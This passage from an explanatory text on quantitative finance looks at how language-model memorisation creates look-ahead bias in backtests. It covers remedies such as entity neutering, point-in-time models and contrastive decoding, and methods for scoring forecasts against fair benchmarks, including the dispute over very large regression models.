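With w = 0.5, the factor w(2 − w) is 0.75, so half the leaked signal gives 75% of the full inflation. For example, if the forecast without leakage is 40% and the event happens, the squared error is 0.36. Moving the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the error to 0.09. The error falls most when the outcome was surprising and the model remembers it well, so the average rate of memorisation is a poor measure of the inflation.

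Zhang and Stadie used yes-or-no event forecasts, not returns. If the same formula applied to returns, even a tiny leak could badly distort the measured results of a ranking strategy. For a well-calibrated, leak-free return forecast with a correlation of 0.05, setting w to 0.01 for every stock lowers the squared error by only about 2% but raises the correlation to about 0.24, well above the first section's limit of 0.16 for a believable strategy.

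Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to separate leakage from recency. The first, regression discontinuity, compares questions settled just before the cutoff with those settled just after it. Legitimate knowledge should change gradually across that date, while memory of outcomes stops, so a sudden rise in error suggests leakage. The second method measures how performance changes from before the cutoff to after it, and subtracts the change in a clean control model from the change in the tested model. The control's training data must contain no later information about the questions, and its accuracy must decline over time at the same rate as the tested model's. Using the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control produced apparent leakage where a better-matched control had shown none.

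One test of the methods used two copies of a model trained on the same documents, except that only one copy saw the outcomes. That copy's squared error jumped by 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other. But seeing the outcomes had inflated its apparent accuracy by an average of only 0.024 per question. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", which biased the copy towards "no" and made its later forecasts worse, which enlarged the jump. A jump can therefore reveal leakage without showing how large the correction should be.

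Among the models current at the time, only GPT-5.5 showed a clear jump, of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. That result rests on only 60 questions before the cutoff and 339 after it. Five other models that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison showed no significant leakage after adjustment, but the tests could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.05 to 0.10 or more.

These results don't contradict the evidence that models memorize financial data. A jump appears only if the model has memorized data right up to the cutoff being tested. If Llama memorized little from 2021 onward, a test at December 2023 could find nothing even though the model has memorized Kodak's rise in 2020.

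Returns are also much noisier. The difference between a strategy's Sharpe ratio in the six months before a cutoff and in the six months after has a standard error of about 2, so only a drop of at least about 4 would be significant. Testing many separate forecasts, as LAP does, is more likely to detect a leak.

### Pretrained time-series models

Some pretrained models learn from numerical series instead of text. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests five types of these models, each with separate versions trained on data up to the end of successive years. It compares the forecasts that different versions make from the same return history.

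Among models trained on US returns, versions also trained on later data usually forecast the US market worse, with higher average squared error in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast horizon. Let e be the error of the forecast made without later data, and r the amount that the later version adds to that forecast. Squared error then falls by 2·E[e·r] − E[r²], so large changes help only if they align closely with the original errors. Here the changes were large but poorly aligned. For models trained on global data, the median effect of including later data was a small improvement.

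A numerical history also lacks a company name and date that the model could link to an outcome, which may explain why the model doesn't recall outcomes the way Llama recalled Kodak's. The backtest still breaks the rule that a forecast can use only information available at the time, even when the later data make the result worse.

### The news score in the example strategy

Suppose one input to the example strategy is a language model's score for each company's latest news, and the model's stated training cutoff is December 2023. The years 2010 to 2023, which are 14 of the 16 test years, fall before the cutoff. The researcher asks the model whether each stock rose or fell over the 20 trading days of its label, and finds that the score predicts returns much better where LAP is high.

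Removing the language model's score and retraining lowers the annual gross return from 9% to 8%. Volatility stays at 10%, so the Sharpe ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The lost percentage point may have come partly from the language model's skill at reading news and partly from its recall of outcomes. To separate the two, the researcher needs a score produced without hindsight. Masking company names, using a model with an earlier training cutoff or running a live trial might provide one.

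## Testing language models without hindsight

A researcher can keep hindsight out of a language model's forecasts by changing the text the model is given, its training text, how it produces an answer, or the test period. Engelberg, He and colleagues (2026) survey the first two approaches in *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models*. They treat the size of the bias as something to measure in each application, and point out that measuring it requires a benchmark that is itself free of look-ahead bias.

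### Hiding the company

The simplest remedy is to remove the names that link a text to an outcome the model has memorized. In 2023, Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin replaced company names in news headlines with random strings, had a GPT model rate the original and altered headlines, and simulated trading on both sets of ratings. Within the model's training period, trading on the altered headlines did significantly better, whereas hiding the names should have reduced profits if the ratings had relied on memorized returns.

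Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which the model's general associations with a company interfere with its reading of the headline. Hiding the company's name removes both recall and distraction, so the change in profit measures only their combined effect and doesn't rule out recall.

Masking also fails when the rest of the text identifies the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models could work out hidden names and dates from small clues. A headline about a $765 million government loan to help a former camera-film maker produce drug ingredients still points to Kodak. Numerical data can also reveal the date. A market index that loses a third of its value in five weeks and then recovers suggests early 2020.

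Entity neutering goes further than masking. Mullins, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, describes the procedure in a seminar abstract:

1. A language model masks the terms that relate to the company.
2. It paraphrases the text, so that distinctive wording disappears too.
3. A separate model tries to name the company. If it succeeds, the first model repeats the process.

In a sample of more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models identified the company in the neutered text no better than chance. For articles whose company the models failed to identify, sentiment ratings of the original and neutered versions agreed more than 90% of the time, and the two sets of ratings predicted returns about equally well. Mullins and co-authors treat the remaining difference in predictive power as an upper bound on look-ahead bias, since neutering may also remove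 useful information.

That bound holds only if distraction is small, because

original result − neutered result = look-ahead bias + value of lost information − harm from distraction.

If the harm from distraction outweighs the value of the lost information, as Glasserman and Lin's result suggests it might, the difference understates the bias. The articles that the procedure fails to neuter may also matter, because they probably include many unusual, heavily reported events, which a model is most likely to remember. For Kodak, the procedure would have to remove so much about the loan that little news remained.

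Removing a company's name from the text doesn't necessarily hide the period. If an anonymous airline is cancelling flights because of a virus, the model can infer that the year is 2020 and forecast a fall in airline shares because its training data recorded one. A long-short portfolio offsets much of the advantage from memorized market-wide returns, but not the advantage from memorized differences between industries.

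### Training only on earlier text

A more thorough remedy is to train a series of models, each on text from before a given date, and make each forecast using only the version available at the time. Researchers call these chronologically consistent or point-in-time models. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, a 2024 study of events nobody could have predicted found this approach worked.

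Three groups have released such models with yearly cutoffs. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built ChronoBERT, which converts text into numbers for use in other models, and ChronoGPT, which generates text. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve larger models that can follow simple instructions. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained larger ones still, including PIT-4B. The table measures training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

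| Models | Parameters | Cutoffs | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT | 149 million | 1999–2024 | 7 billion tokens from before 2000, used many times, then 65 billion later tokens added year by year |
| ChronoGPT (first release) | 124 million | 1999–2024 | The same sources, with fewer repetitions |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 2013–2024 | About 100 billion tokens for each model, starting from scratch each time |
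| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 2013–2024 | 1 trillion tokens in date order |

The dates on the training text have to be reliable. Yan and colleagues use the date a web crawler collected each page. A page collected in 2015 may be much older, but it can't contain anything written after 2015.

Instruction data, the example questions and answers that teach a model to respond to requests, are harder to date because modern people or models usually write them. Kelly and colleagues filter existing sets to remove references to later events. Yan and colleagues instead have a modern model turn each year's web pages into questions and answers, using only words from the source page and a fixed list of connecting words. This keeps out later facts, although the modern model's knowledge of later events could still slightly influence which questions it asks.

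To check for leaks, He and colleagues asked each ChronoBERT version to fill in the name of the president inaugurated after a given election. No version named a first-term president who took office after its cutoff. The test covers only a few famous events, so it would miss most leaks. Yan and colleagues used a broader check based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For company headlines, each model's perplexity began to rise steadily around its cutoff, as expected if the model had seen no later text.

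Point-in-time models are still weaker than ordinary ones. On seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge, PIT-4B averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size with no date restriction. On a set of easy school science questions, PIT-4B scored 54.4% and Gemma 81.8%. Training also takes a lot of computing time, about 2,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for each DatedGPT model. Even PIT-4B is far too small to stand in for the leading models of 2026, so researchers can't use these series to find out how a modern trading agent would have done in 2015.

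A model trained only on text available at the time still benefits from one kind of hindsight. ChronoBERT's design and training methods date from the 2020s, so no investor could have used it to read the news in 2008. Investors in 2008 also didn't have to compete with other traders using language models. The backtest can show that the news contained information about later returns, but its profits are a poor guide to what a similar strategy would earn now.

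### Subtracting memory from the answer

When retraining is too expensive, a researcher can try to correct an existing model's output. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) proposes FinCAD, which uses contrastive decoding. FinCAD gives the model a second prompt designed to bring out memorised outcomes, then moves the forecast away from the answer to that prompt. The strength of the correction varies with the company and the date.

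A common form of contrastive decoding scores each possible answer as

(1 + α)·log P(answer, ordinary prompt) − α·log P(answer, memory prompt),

where α sets the strength, and then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model puts the chance of a rise at 80% after reading a headline, and at 95% when the second prompt asks it to recall the outcome. With α = 0.5, the corrected chance of a rise is 65%. With α = 1 it is 46%, so the forecast changes direction.

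The right strength for the correction depends on how much of the original forecast came from the model's memory, which the researcher doesn't know. A forecast based only on good news often agrees with a memory of the price rise that followed, so a correction that is too strong also removes real forecasting skill.

The correction therefore needs testing on data from before and after the training cutoff. After the cutoff, the model has no outcomes to remember, so a good correction should leave performance about the same. If performance falls, the method is removing something other than memory. A working correction should lower performance before the cutoff, but a drop there doesn't show that it removed the right amount. The method also needs the model's probabilities for each word, which companies that sell access to closed models don't always provide.

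### Waiting for new outcomes

A model can't have memorised something that happened after its training ended, so researchers who test it on later data can use the original text and the strongest available model. They need to know when the training data end, and a vendor's stated cutoff is only a rough guide. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, an audit called HindsightBench found that the knowledge of 2026 models actually ended three to six months before the stated date. For some 2025 models, the gap was up to eight months.

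If a model's stated training cutoff is later than the true one, the researcher loses some usable test data, but this doesn't create a leak. Later updates to the model can leak future information, as can a search tool that returns articles published after the forecast date.

The larger problem is that the example strategy has only two years of data from after its language model's cutoff. Even if the strategy with the news score had a true Sharpe ratio of 0.9, its expected t-statistic over those two years would be only 1.3.

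Finding out whether the news score improves the strategy would take far longer. Suppose the strategy earns 9% with the score and 8% without it, both at 10% volatility, and the two versions' returns have a correlation of 0.9. The one-point difference then has a volatility of about 4.5% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.22. By the formula in the first section, a test would need about 157 years of returns to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

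Testing many individual forecasts instead of one portfolio makes better use of a short period. *NoLBERT Calls It* (2026) used contracts on Kalshi that pay a dollar if a company's executives say a particular word on their next earnings call. Its language model was trained on text published between 1976 and 1995, then on earnings calls up to 2023. The test covered 70,231 contracts on calls in 2025 and 2026.

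The model cut squared error by 2.7% compared with a model that used only how often executives had said the word before, matching models trained on modern text. Trading on its disagreements with the market price earned 5.4 cents per contract after fees (t = 3.7), compared with 0.3 cents for the same rule using the price alone. Words on the same call are related, so the 70,231 contracts are not all independent tests, and skill at predicting words may not carry over to returns. But the result shows that a model can read financial text usefully without having learned about the period in advance.

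Comparing results before and after a model's training cutoff is less informative. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, *Profit Mirage* found that the Sharpe ratios of language model trading agents fell by 51–62% after the cutoff. Memorisation could explain the drop, but so could a less favourable market or outdated knowledge, an effect Zhang and Stadie showed for event forecasts.

Live paper trading, which places simulated orders at current prices, also protects against hindsight by the researcher if the researcher fixes the model version, prompt and trading rule in advance and records every forecast before the outcome. But a live trial can't be sped up, and the vendor may withdraw the model before the trial has lasted long enough to be informative. Simulated orders also don't move prices, so the trial can't show how the strategy would trade at scale.

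### How large is the bias?

Yan and colleagues report a highly significant "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, while He and colleagues call the look-ahead bias in their return forecasts "modest". Both studies forecast next-day stock returns from headlines, but with different methods.

Songrun He and colleagues converted each company's daily headlines into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A regression fitted on earlier months turned the embeddings into return forecasts. Each day, the strategy bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest. From January 2008 to July 2023, it had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80 with ChronoBERT and 4.90 with Llama 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.315). With ChronoGPT the ratio was 4.48, significantly below Llama's (p = 0.027).

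Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters, over 50 times as many as ChronoBERT, so this comparison can't separate the effect of hindsight from the effects of size and design. Two other results support He and colleagues' conclusion better. Over the same years, ChronoBERT versions with later cutoffs did about as well as versions with earlier ones. StoriesLM, a small model trained on news published up to 1963, still reached 3.42. Most of the measured predictability therefore did not depend on knowledge of the test period.

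Yan and colleagues asked each model to rate a headline as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's share price. They used 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean test, each year's headlines went to the version trained on text up to the end of the previous year. In the contaminated test, the 2024 version rated all of them. The premium comes from this regression:

next-day return = b₁·(clean rating) + b₂·(2024 rating − clean rating) + company and date effects + error.

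The 26.4 bp is the extra return associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the ratings (t = 10.65). It does not measure how much hindsight improved the forecasts, because b₂ can be positive without any hindsight. For example, if two analysts make different mistakes, combining their opinions gives a better forecast than using the first one's alone, even if neither analyst is better overall.

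The published figures make it possible to estimate how much this matters:

- Dividing each effect in basis points by its regression coefficient gives standard deviations of 0.64 for the clean ratings, 0.53 for the 2024 ratings and 0.56 for the difference.
- These imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the two sets of ratings.
- If the 2024 version had been exactly as good as the clean ones, at 28.3 bp per standard deviation, the regression would still have given a premium of about 28.3/(1 + 0.56) × 0.56/0.53, or 19 bp.

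So most of the 26.4 bp would have appeared without any advantage from later data. A direct comparison of the two tests is a better measure, and its size depends on what the researcher compares:

| Measure | DatedGPT, clean | DatedGPT, 2024 version | PIT-4B, clean | PIT-4B, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return per standard deviation of the rating | 28.3 bp | 33.0 bp | 29.6 bp | 32.7 bp |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 3.20 | 3.65 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
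| Average daily return of the long-short portfolio | 0.73% | 1.02% | 0.57% | 0.90% |

The 2024 version of DatedGPT raises the effect per standard deviation by 17%, the Sharpe ratio by 14% and the average daily return by 40%. The Sharpe ratio rises less than the return because the portfolio also becomes more volatile. Some of the gain may come from better language skills, since the 2024 version averaged 41.8 on general tests, compared with 39.4 for the 2013 version. Yan and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because PIT-4B's clean versions performed steadily from year to year.

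The two studies can therefore both be right, since a gain of 4–14% in the Sharpe ratio can be real and still be modest next to the total. The difference in methods may also explain why He and colleagues found a smaller effect. When a model rates a headline directly, what it memorised about that company's outcome can change that one rating. A regression applies the same weights to every company, so memorised outcomes help only if the embeddings represent good outcomes consistently. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found memorised information in embeddings, so the regression probably reduces the problem without removing it. ChronoBERT is also much smaller than DatedGPT and has less room to memorise individual events.

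Kelly and colleagues' test of PIT-4B supports this explanation. They formed portfolios from embeddings of each month's news and measured the following month's returns from 2014 to May 2020. The clean versions had Sharpe ratios of about 1.0 to 1.5, close to those of versions trained on the full period. This family of models had gained from later text when rating headlines directly, but it showed no clear gain through embeddings. However, the two tests also used different forecast horizons, and a Sharpe ratio measured over less than six and a half years has a standard error of about 0.4, so this test could have missed a moderate bias.

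*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) found a much larger gap. A strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.38 with a ChronoGPT model whose training ended in 1999, 1.79 with RoBERTa, an older model trained on later text, and 3.62 with Llama-2. Llama-2's higher ratio may come from hindsight, but it is also a larger model. The ChronoGPT model's training text also lacked the names of many companies and products in the news. An investor would not have faced this handicap, because they could have updated the model each year.

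None of these news studies describes deducting trading costs, so their Sharpe ratios should all be read as gross. The daily ratios are also well above 2.5, the figure given earlier as the highest believable for a real strategy. The ChronoBERT portfolio of He et al. earned about 24 bp a day. If it replaced all its holdings daily, it would trade $4 for every $1 of capital, and a cost of 6 bp per dollar traded would use up the whole return. The Sharpe ratios are useful for comparing models, but they don't show what an investor could have earned.

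### Choosing a remedy

The choice between point-in-time models and neutered text, which has identifying details removed, depends mainly on how much skill the task requires. Small point-in-time models already rate short headlines well, and comparing models from the same family trained with and without later text gives a direct estimate of the bias. Long reports or chains of reasoning may need a stronger model, in which case a researcher can neuter the text for the historical test and keep the original text for a test after the model's training cutoff. The model has no outcomes to recall after the cutoff, so if neutering also changes the results there, the change must come from lost information or reduced distraction. Subtracting this change from the one in the historical test gives a rough estimate of the bias, provided neutering affects the news in both periods similarly.

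A researcher using point-in-time language models should also rate each headline in the return model's training data with the version from the end of the year before the headline appeared. A forecast for 2010 could validly use ratings of 2003 headlines by a version with a 2009 cutoff, because everything in that version was public by then. But those ratings may reflect what happened after 2003, so they would look more reliable in training than new ratings will be in 2010, and the return model would give the ratings too much weight.

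Only the ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT series go back far enough for the example strategy, whose data begin in 2000. Adding a news score from ChronoBERT raises the annual gross return from 8% to 8.2%, whereas the original news score had added a full percentage point. The difference could reflect either hindsight in the original model or its better reading, since it is larger. The 0.2-point gain is too small to distinguish from luck in 16 years of data, so the researcher leaves the news score out, and the strategy stays at 8% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.8.

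## Scoring forecasts against a fair benchmark

With the leaks removed, the example strategy earns 8% a year before costs. That doesn't show that its model is any good, because a much simpler rule might have earned as much. Researchers compare a model's forecasts with a benchmark, a forecast that anyone could have made without the model. A badly chosen benchmark can make a useless model look skilful.

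### Out-of-sample R²

The usual score is the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(r − f)² / Σ(r − b)²

Here r is the actual return, f is the model's forecast, b is the benchmark forecast, and the sums cover every forecast in the test period. Perfect forecasts score 1, and a model that is only as accurate as the benchmark scores 0. A less accurate model gets a negative score, which is common.

For a market index, the standard benchmark is the historical mean, the average excess return from the start of the data up to the forecast date. Suppose the market's monthly excess return has a true mean of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 4.5%. A constant forecast of 0.6% gives no information about when the market will rise or fall, but it has a lower squared error than a forecast of zero. Its R² against a benchmark of zero is about 1.7%.

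For single stocks, the historical mean is too easy to beat, as Gu, Kelly and Xiu argue in the study of US stocks described earlier. Suppose a stock has a true monthly mean return of 0.8%, a standard deviation of 12% and five years of past returns. Error in the estimated mean adds 1/60 of the variance, or 1.7%, to the benchmark's expected squared error, while forecasting zero adds only 0.4% of the variance. Forecasting zero for every such stock therefore gives an R² of about 1.2% against their historical means, even though the forecast contains no information. For this reason, Gu and colleagues used zero as their benchmark. Their best model had a monthly R² of only 0.40% against zero, and they reported that switching to historical means would have raised the R² of all their methods by roughly three percentage points.

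*Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) also compares large models of the kind discussed below with a forecast of zero. It notes that R² in return prediction rarely exceeds 5%.

### Direction, rank and profit

Directional accuracy is the share of forecasts that get the sign of the return right. It also needs a benchmark, and 50% is often too low. With the mean and volatility assumed above, and normally distributed returns, the market rises in about 55% of months, so a forecaster who always predicts a rise is right that often. Directional accuracy also counts a move of 0.1% the same as a move of 10%, so a model can be right on most days and still lose money if it gets the large moves wrong.

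A long-short strategy depends on the order of the forecasts, which rank correlation measures. On each date, the researcher ranks the n stocks by forecast and by actual return, and calculates

rank correlation = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a stock's two ranks. If a model ranks five stocks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and they finish 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then Σd² is 4 and the rank correlation is 0.8. The researcher then averages over all dates. For real return forecasts, the average is usually a few hundredths.

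Squared error can conflict with both measures because it also depends on the size of the forecasts. Suppose the best possible forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with returns and an R² of 0.25% against a forecast of zero. Multiplying them by k changes the R² to (2k − k²) × 0.25%. With k = 3, R² falls to −0.75%, but the stocks stay in the same order and an equally weighted long-short portfolio earns the same profit. Conversely, a model that forecasts almost the same small return for every stock has a low squared error but may rank the stocks no better than chance.

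Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested a boosted-tree model on daily US stock returns. The model had an R² slightly below zero and got the direction right about 51% of the time. Its long-short portfolio, traded daily, nevertheless had Sharpe ratios of 5.70 to 6.72 before trading costs, depending on how many days of past returns the model used.

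They also tested Chronos, a model pretrained on general time series. Fine-tuning it on financial data reduced its squared error at three of four input lengths, in one case raising R² from −23.84% to −2.30%. But the fine-tuned model's best Sharpe ratio was only 0.07, so the lower error did not produce a useful ranking of stocks. Without fine-tuning, Chronos reached a Sharpe ratio of 2.92 at the longest input length, the one where fine-tuning increased the squared error.

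### What a small R² is worth to an investor

John Campbell and Samuel Thompson showed in 2008 why even a tiny R² can matter. They considered an investor who divides money between the stock market and cash, and who holds more stocks when the forecast return is higher. Let S be the market's monthly Sharpe ratio and γ the investor's aversion to risk. The investor's position is the forecast excess return divided by γ times the variance of the part of returns that the forecast doesn't explain. The average monthly excess return is then

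- without the predictor: S²/γ;
- with the predictor: (S² + R²) / (γ(1 − R²)).

Suppose the market's annual Sharpe ratio is 0.4, so S² is 0.16/12, or 0.0133. If γ is 3 and the monthly R² is 0.5%, the investor's average excess return rises from 5.3% to 7.4% a year, a gain of 38%.

The gain is large because the average reward for risk is small, which makes R² large relative to S². Part of the extra return comes from taking more risk, so the Sharpe ratio rises by less, from 0.40 to about 0.47. The calculation assumes that the investor knows the true relationship, can borrow freely and pays no trading costs.

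### Testing whether one forecast beats another

A positive R² may be luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995:

1. For each date, calculate the difference d between the two models' squared errors.
2. Average d over the test period.
3. Divide the average by its standard error, allowing for correlation between dates.

If the two models are equally accurate, the result roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. The method also works with other loss measures, such as absolute error.

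The test is misleading when one model is a special case of the other, as when a regression on the dividend yield is compared with the historical mean. Researchers call such models nested, because setting the yield's coefficient to zero turns the regression into the historical mean. If the true coefficient is zero, the regression's estimate of it will still be slightly off, which adds noise to the forecasts. The regression's expected squared error is therefore higher, and a test centred on a zero difference in error is biased against it.

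Todd Clark and Kenneth West corrected this in 2007. Let f₁ be the smaller model's forecast, f₂ the larger model's, and e₁ and e₂ their errors. Since e₂ = e₁ − (f₂ − f₁),

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(f₂ − f₁) − (f₂ − f₁)².

If the extra predictor is useless, e₁ is unpredictable and the first term, 2e₁(f₂ − f₁), averages zero. The second term is never positive and is the penalty for estimating a coefficient that should be zero. Clark and West add this penalty back, leaving only the first term, and test whether its average is above zero.

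With a benchmark of zero, e₁ is the return itself and the quantity becomes 2·r·f₂, which is twice the profit of a trader whose position equals the forecast. The Clark–West test with a zero benchmark is therefore a test of trading profit. The test can also be significant when R² is negative, in which case the predictors contain some information but the fitted model is too noisy to beat the benchmark on squared error.

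Kılıç (2025), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, used both tests on eight currencies. With short training windows, a regression with 12,000 features had up to 97% less squared error than an ordinary regression. The usual benchmark for currencies, a forecast of no change, is much harder to beat. The large model did significantly better than this benchmark for only three currencies with one set of predictors and one currency with the other. Its average R² across the currencies was negative at every window length. The 97% reduction is therefore due more to how badly an ordinary regression does with 12 months of data than to the accuracy of the large model.

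All these tests need standard errors that allow for serial correlation, the correlation between scores on nearby dates. The example strategy makes weekly forecasts of 20-day returns, so outcomes one, two and three weeks apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If the forecasts change little from week to week, the scores have about the same correlations. The variance of their average is then 1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4 times as large as for independent scores, which doubles the standard error.

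Suppose the average rank correlation over 832 weeks is 0.02, with a weekly standard deviation of 0.10. The naive t-statistic is 5.8, but the correct one is 2.9.

The most common correction, which Whitney Newey and Kenneth West published in 1987, estimates these correlations from the data and gives less weight to those at longer gaps. With three weekly lags, its weights are also 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so it would give a variance multiple of 2.75 instead of 4. Researchers therefore need to include more lags than the number at which the labels overlap.

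### The standard error of a Sharpe ratio

An annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√years if returns are independent. The exact formula for normally distributed returns is √((1 + s²/2)/years), where s is the ratio per trading period. For daily returns, s is so small that the s²/2 term makes almost no difference.

Over the example's 16 test years, the standard error is 0.25. The original gross ratio of 1.2 would have had a t-statistic of 4.8. The corrected ratio of 0.8 has a t-statistic of 3.2 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.3. With two years of data, the standard error would be 0.71 and the interval would run from about −0.6 to 2.2, which is too wide to distinguish an excellent strategy from a losing one.

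### How well market predictors have held up

Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal published the best-known test of market forecasts in 2008. They took 17 variables that earlier researchers had proposed, such as the dividend yield, interest rates and inflation, and compared each variable's forecasts with the historical mean. Most did poorly, and Welch and Goyal concluded that the models would not have helped an investor time the market using only the information available at the time. Campbell and Thompson's calculation was partly a response to this test. They found that some predictors beat the historical mean if they ruled out forecasts that made no economic sense, such as a negative reward for holding stocks.

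In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 papers published after the first study. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out-of-sample. Only a few still performed reasonably well both in-sample and out-of-sample.

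The in-sample failures are striking because the data included the years that the original researchers had used to find the variables. Those years should favour the variables, so the variables must have predicted later returns badly enough to cancel out the earlier evidence. An earlier draft of Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* also checked whether coefficients were similar in both halves of the sample. This check is useful because a predictor whose effect changes sign can look significant on average and still be useless to an investor.

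### The dispute over very large models

These tests mostly used simple regressions, so the same variables might predict returns in more complicated ways. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that they do, and that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. Their method works as follows:

1. Take 14 of Welch and Goyal's variables and the market's latest monthly return.
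2. Multiply the 15 values by random weights, add them up and take the sine or cosine of the sum. Repeat with new weights to produce up to 12,000 features.
3. Regress the last 12 monthly returns on these features, with a penalty on large coefficients.
4. Forecast the next month's return and hold the market in proportion to the forecast.
5. Move forward a month and repeat.

In the lecture *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) advised using the largest model one can compute, though fitting 12,000 coefficients to 12 returns looks absurd by traditional standards. When a model has more coefficients than observations, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the method picks the set with the smallest coefficients overall. Kelly explained that adding features shrinks these coefficients further, which makes the forecasts more stable. More features also let the model approximate complicated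 patterns. On US data from 1926 to 2020, the strategy's Sharpe ratio rose with the number of features to about 0.4, and its alpha relative to the market had a t-statistic of 2.9.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy made money but argues that the model learned nothing from its training data. With more features than months, the forecast is always a weighted average of the 12 training returns, with more weight on months whose predictors resemble today's. Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so the latest month is nearly always the most similar, and recent returns get the most weight. This amounts to a momentum rule, which buys after the market has risen. When the predictors are volatile, even recent months differ from today, so all the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions.

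Nagel wrote this down as a simple rule. It averages the last 12 monthly returns, with weights that decline from 12/78 for the latest month to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors. Then Nagel regressed the large model's profits on the market and on the simple rule's profits:

| Strategy and comparison | t-statistic of alpha | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|
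| Large model, against the market | 2.42 | 0.26 |
| Simple rule, against the market | 3.68 | 0.39 |
| Large model, against the market and the simple rule | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The information ratio is alpha divided by the volatility of the returns that the regression leaves unexplained. Like a Sharpe ratio, it can be multiplied by the square root of the number of years, here about 90, to get the t-statistic. The simple rule did better than the large model and explained about two-thirds of the large model's alpha. The remaining third isn't statistically significant, though a small real advantage would be hard to detect even with 90 years of data.

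Two further experiments tested whether the model learns. Nagel changed the market's returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls, and retrained the model on them. It still traded on momentum and lost money. Nagel also removed most of the predictors' information about returns while preserving their persistence and the timing of their volatile periods, and the model's abnormal returns stayed nearly the same.

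Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, replied that the criticisms have "little bearing" on the original theory or results. A seminar talk at Seoul National University, Yang (2025), in *Virtue of Complexity*, summarises their answers to Nagel:

- When they used fake predictors with the same persistence and correlations but no connection to returns, the forecasting power disappeared.
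- A model can't be expected to find a pattern between predictors and returns after someone has changed only the returns.
- Nagel's rule is a "distillation" of the large model, a simpler copy made by studying it.

The results with fake predictors seem to contradict Nagel's, probably because the two experiments preserved different properties of the predictors. Nagel kept the dates on which the predictors were volatile, and preserving only persistence and correlations doesn't preserve those dates. If the profit comes from taking smaller positions in volatile periods, it would remain in Nagel's experiment but could disappear in the other.

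The second answer is weaker because the model retrained on the altered returns every month and had the chance to adapt. Nagel's point is that twelve months may be too few to learn such a pattern.

The third answer is stronger. Nagel notes that this kind of momentum in the market index is not a well-known anomaly, so an investor decades ago might not have thought of the simple rule. This affects whether the large model would have been useful, but not whether it learned from its data.

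Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, used an even simpler benchmark, the plain average of the last 12 returns. They also added an intercept, a constant term that lets the regression fit the average return directly. The t-statistic of the large model's alpha was 3.18 against the market, but fell to 1.46 once they included a strategy based on the 12-month average. After 1975, the model had no significant alpha even against the market alone, and its Sharpe ratio was 0.34, compared with 0.56 for holding stocks.

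Guo and colleagues also explain why a model's accuracy can improve with size when there is nothing to predict. Under simplifying assumptions, a model fitted to useless features has a squared error that exceeds the unavoidable noise by a fraction 1/(c − 1), where c > 1 is the number of features per observation. The error is twice the noise when c = 2, 10% above it when c = 11, and only 0.1% above it when c = 1,000. The larger model looks better because its forecasts move closer to a constant. When they used validation data to choose the penalty, the model with 12,000 features typically behaved like one with about 2.5 parameters.

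This doesn't explain a positive trading profit, which requires some pattern in returns. Guo and colleagues tested for such a pattern by replacing the predictors with randomly chosen blocks from other dates. About two-thirds of these scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the real version.

Part of the dispute is over whether the model should include an intercept. Yang says that Kelly and Malamud left it out to stop the model from simply learning momentum, and they point out that versions with an intercept closely follow a momentum strategy. Guo and colleagues reply that the original model tracks the average return anyway, because its features don't average zero. In Kılıç's currency tests, a large-model portfolio trained on the longest window had a Sharpe ratio close to 0.40 without an intercept, but its profit was no longer significant once the model included one, because the features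 had been fitting each currency's average drift.

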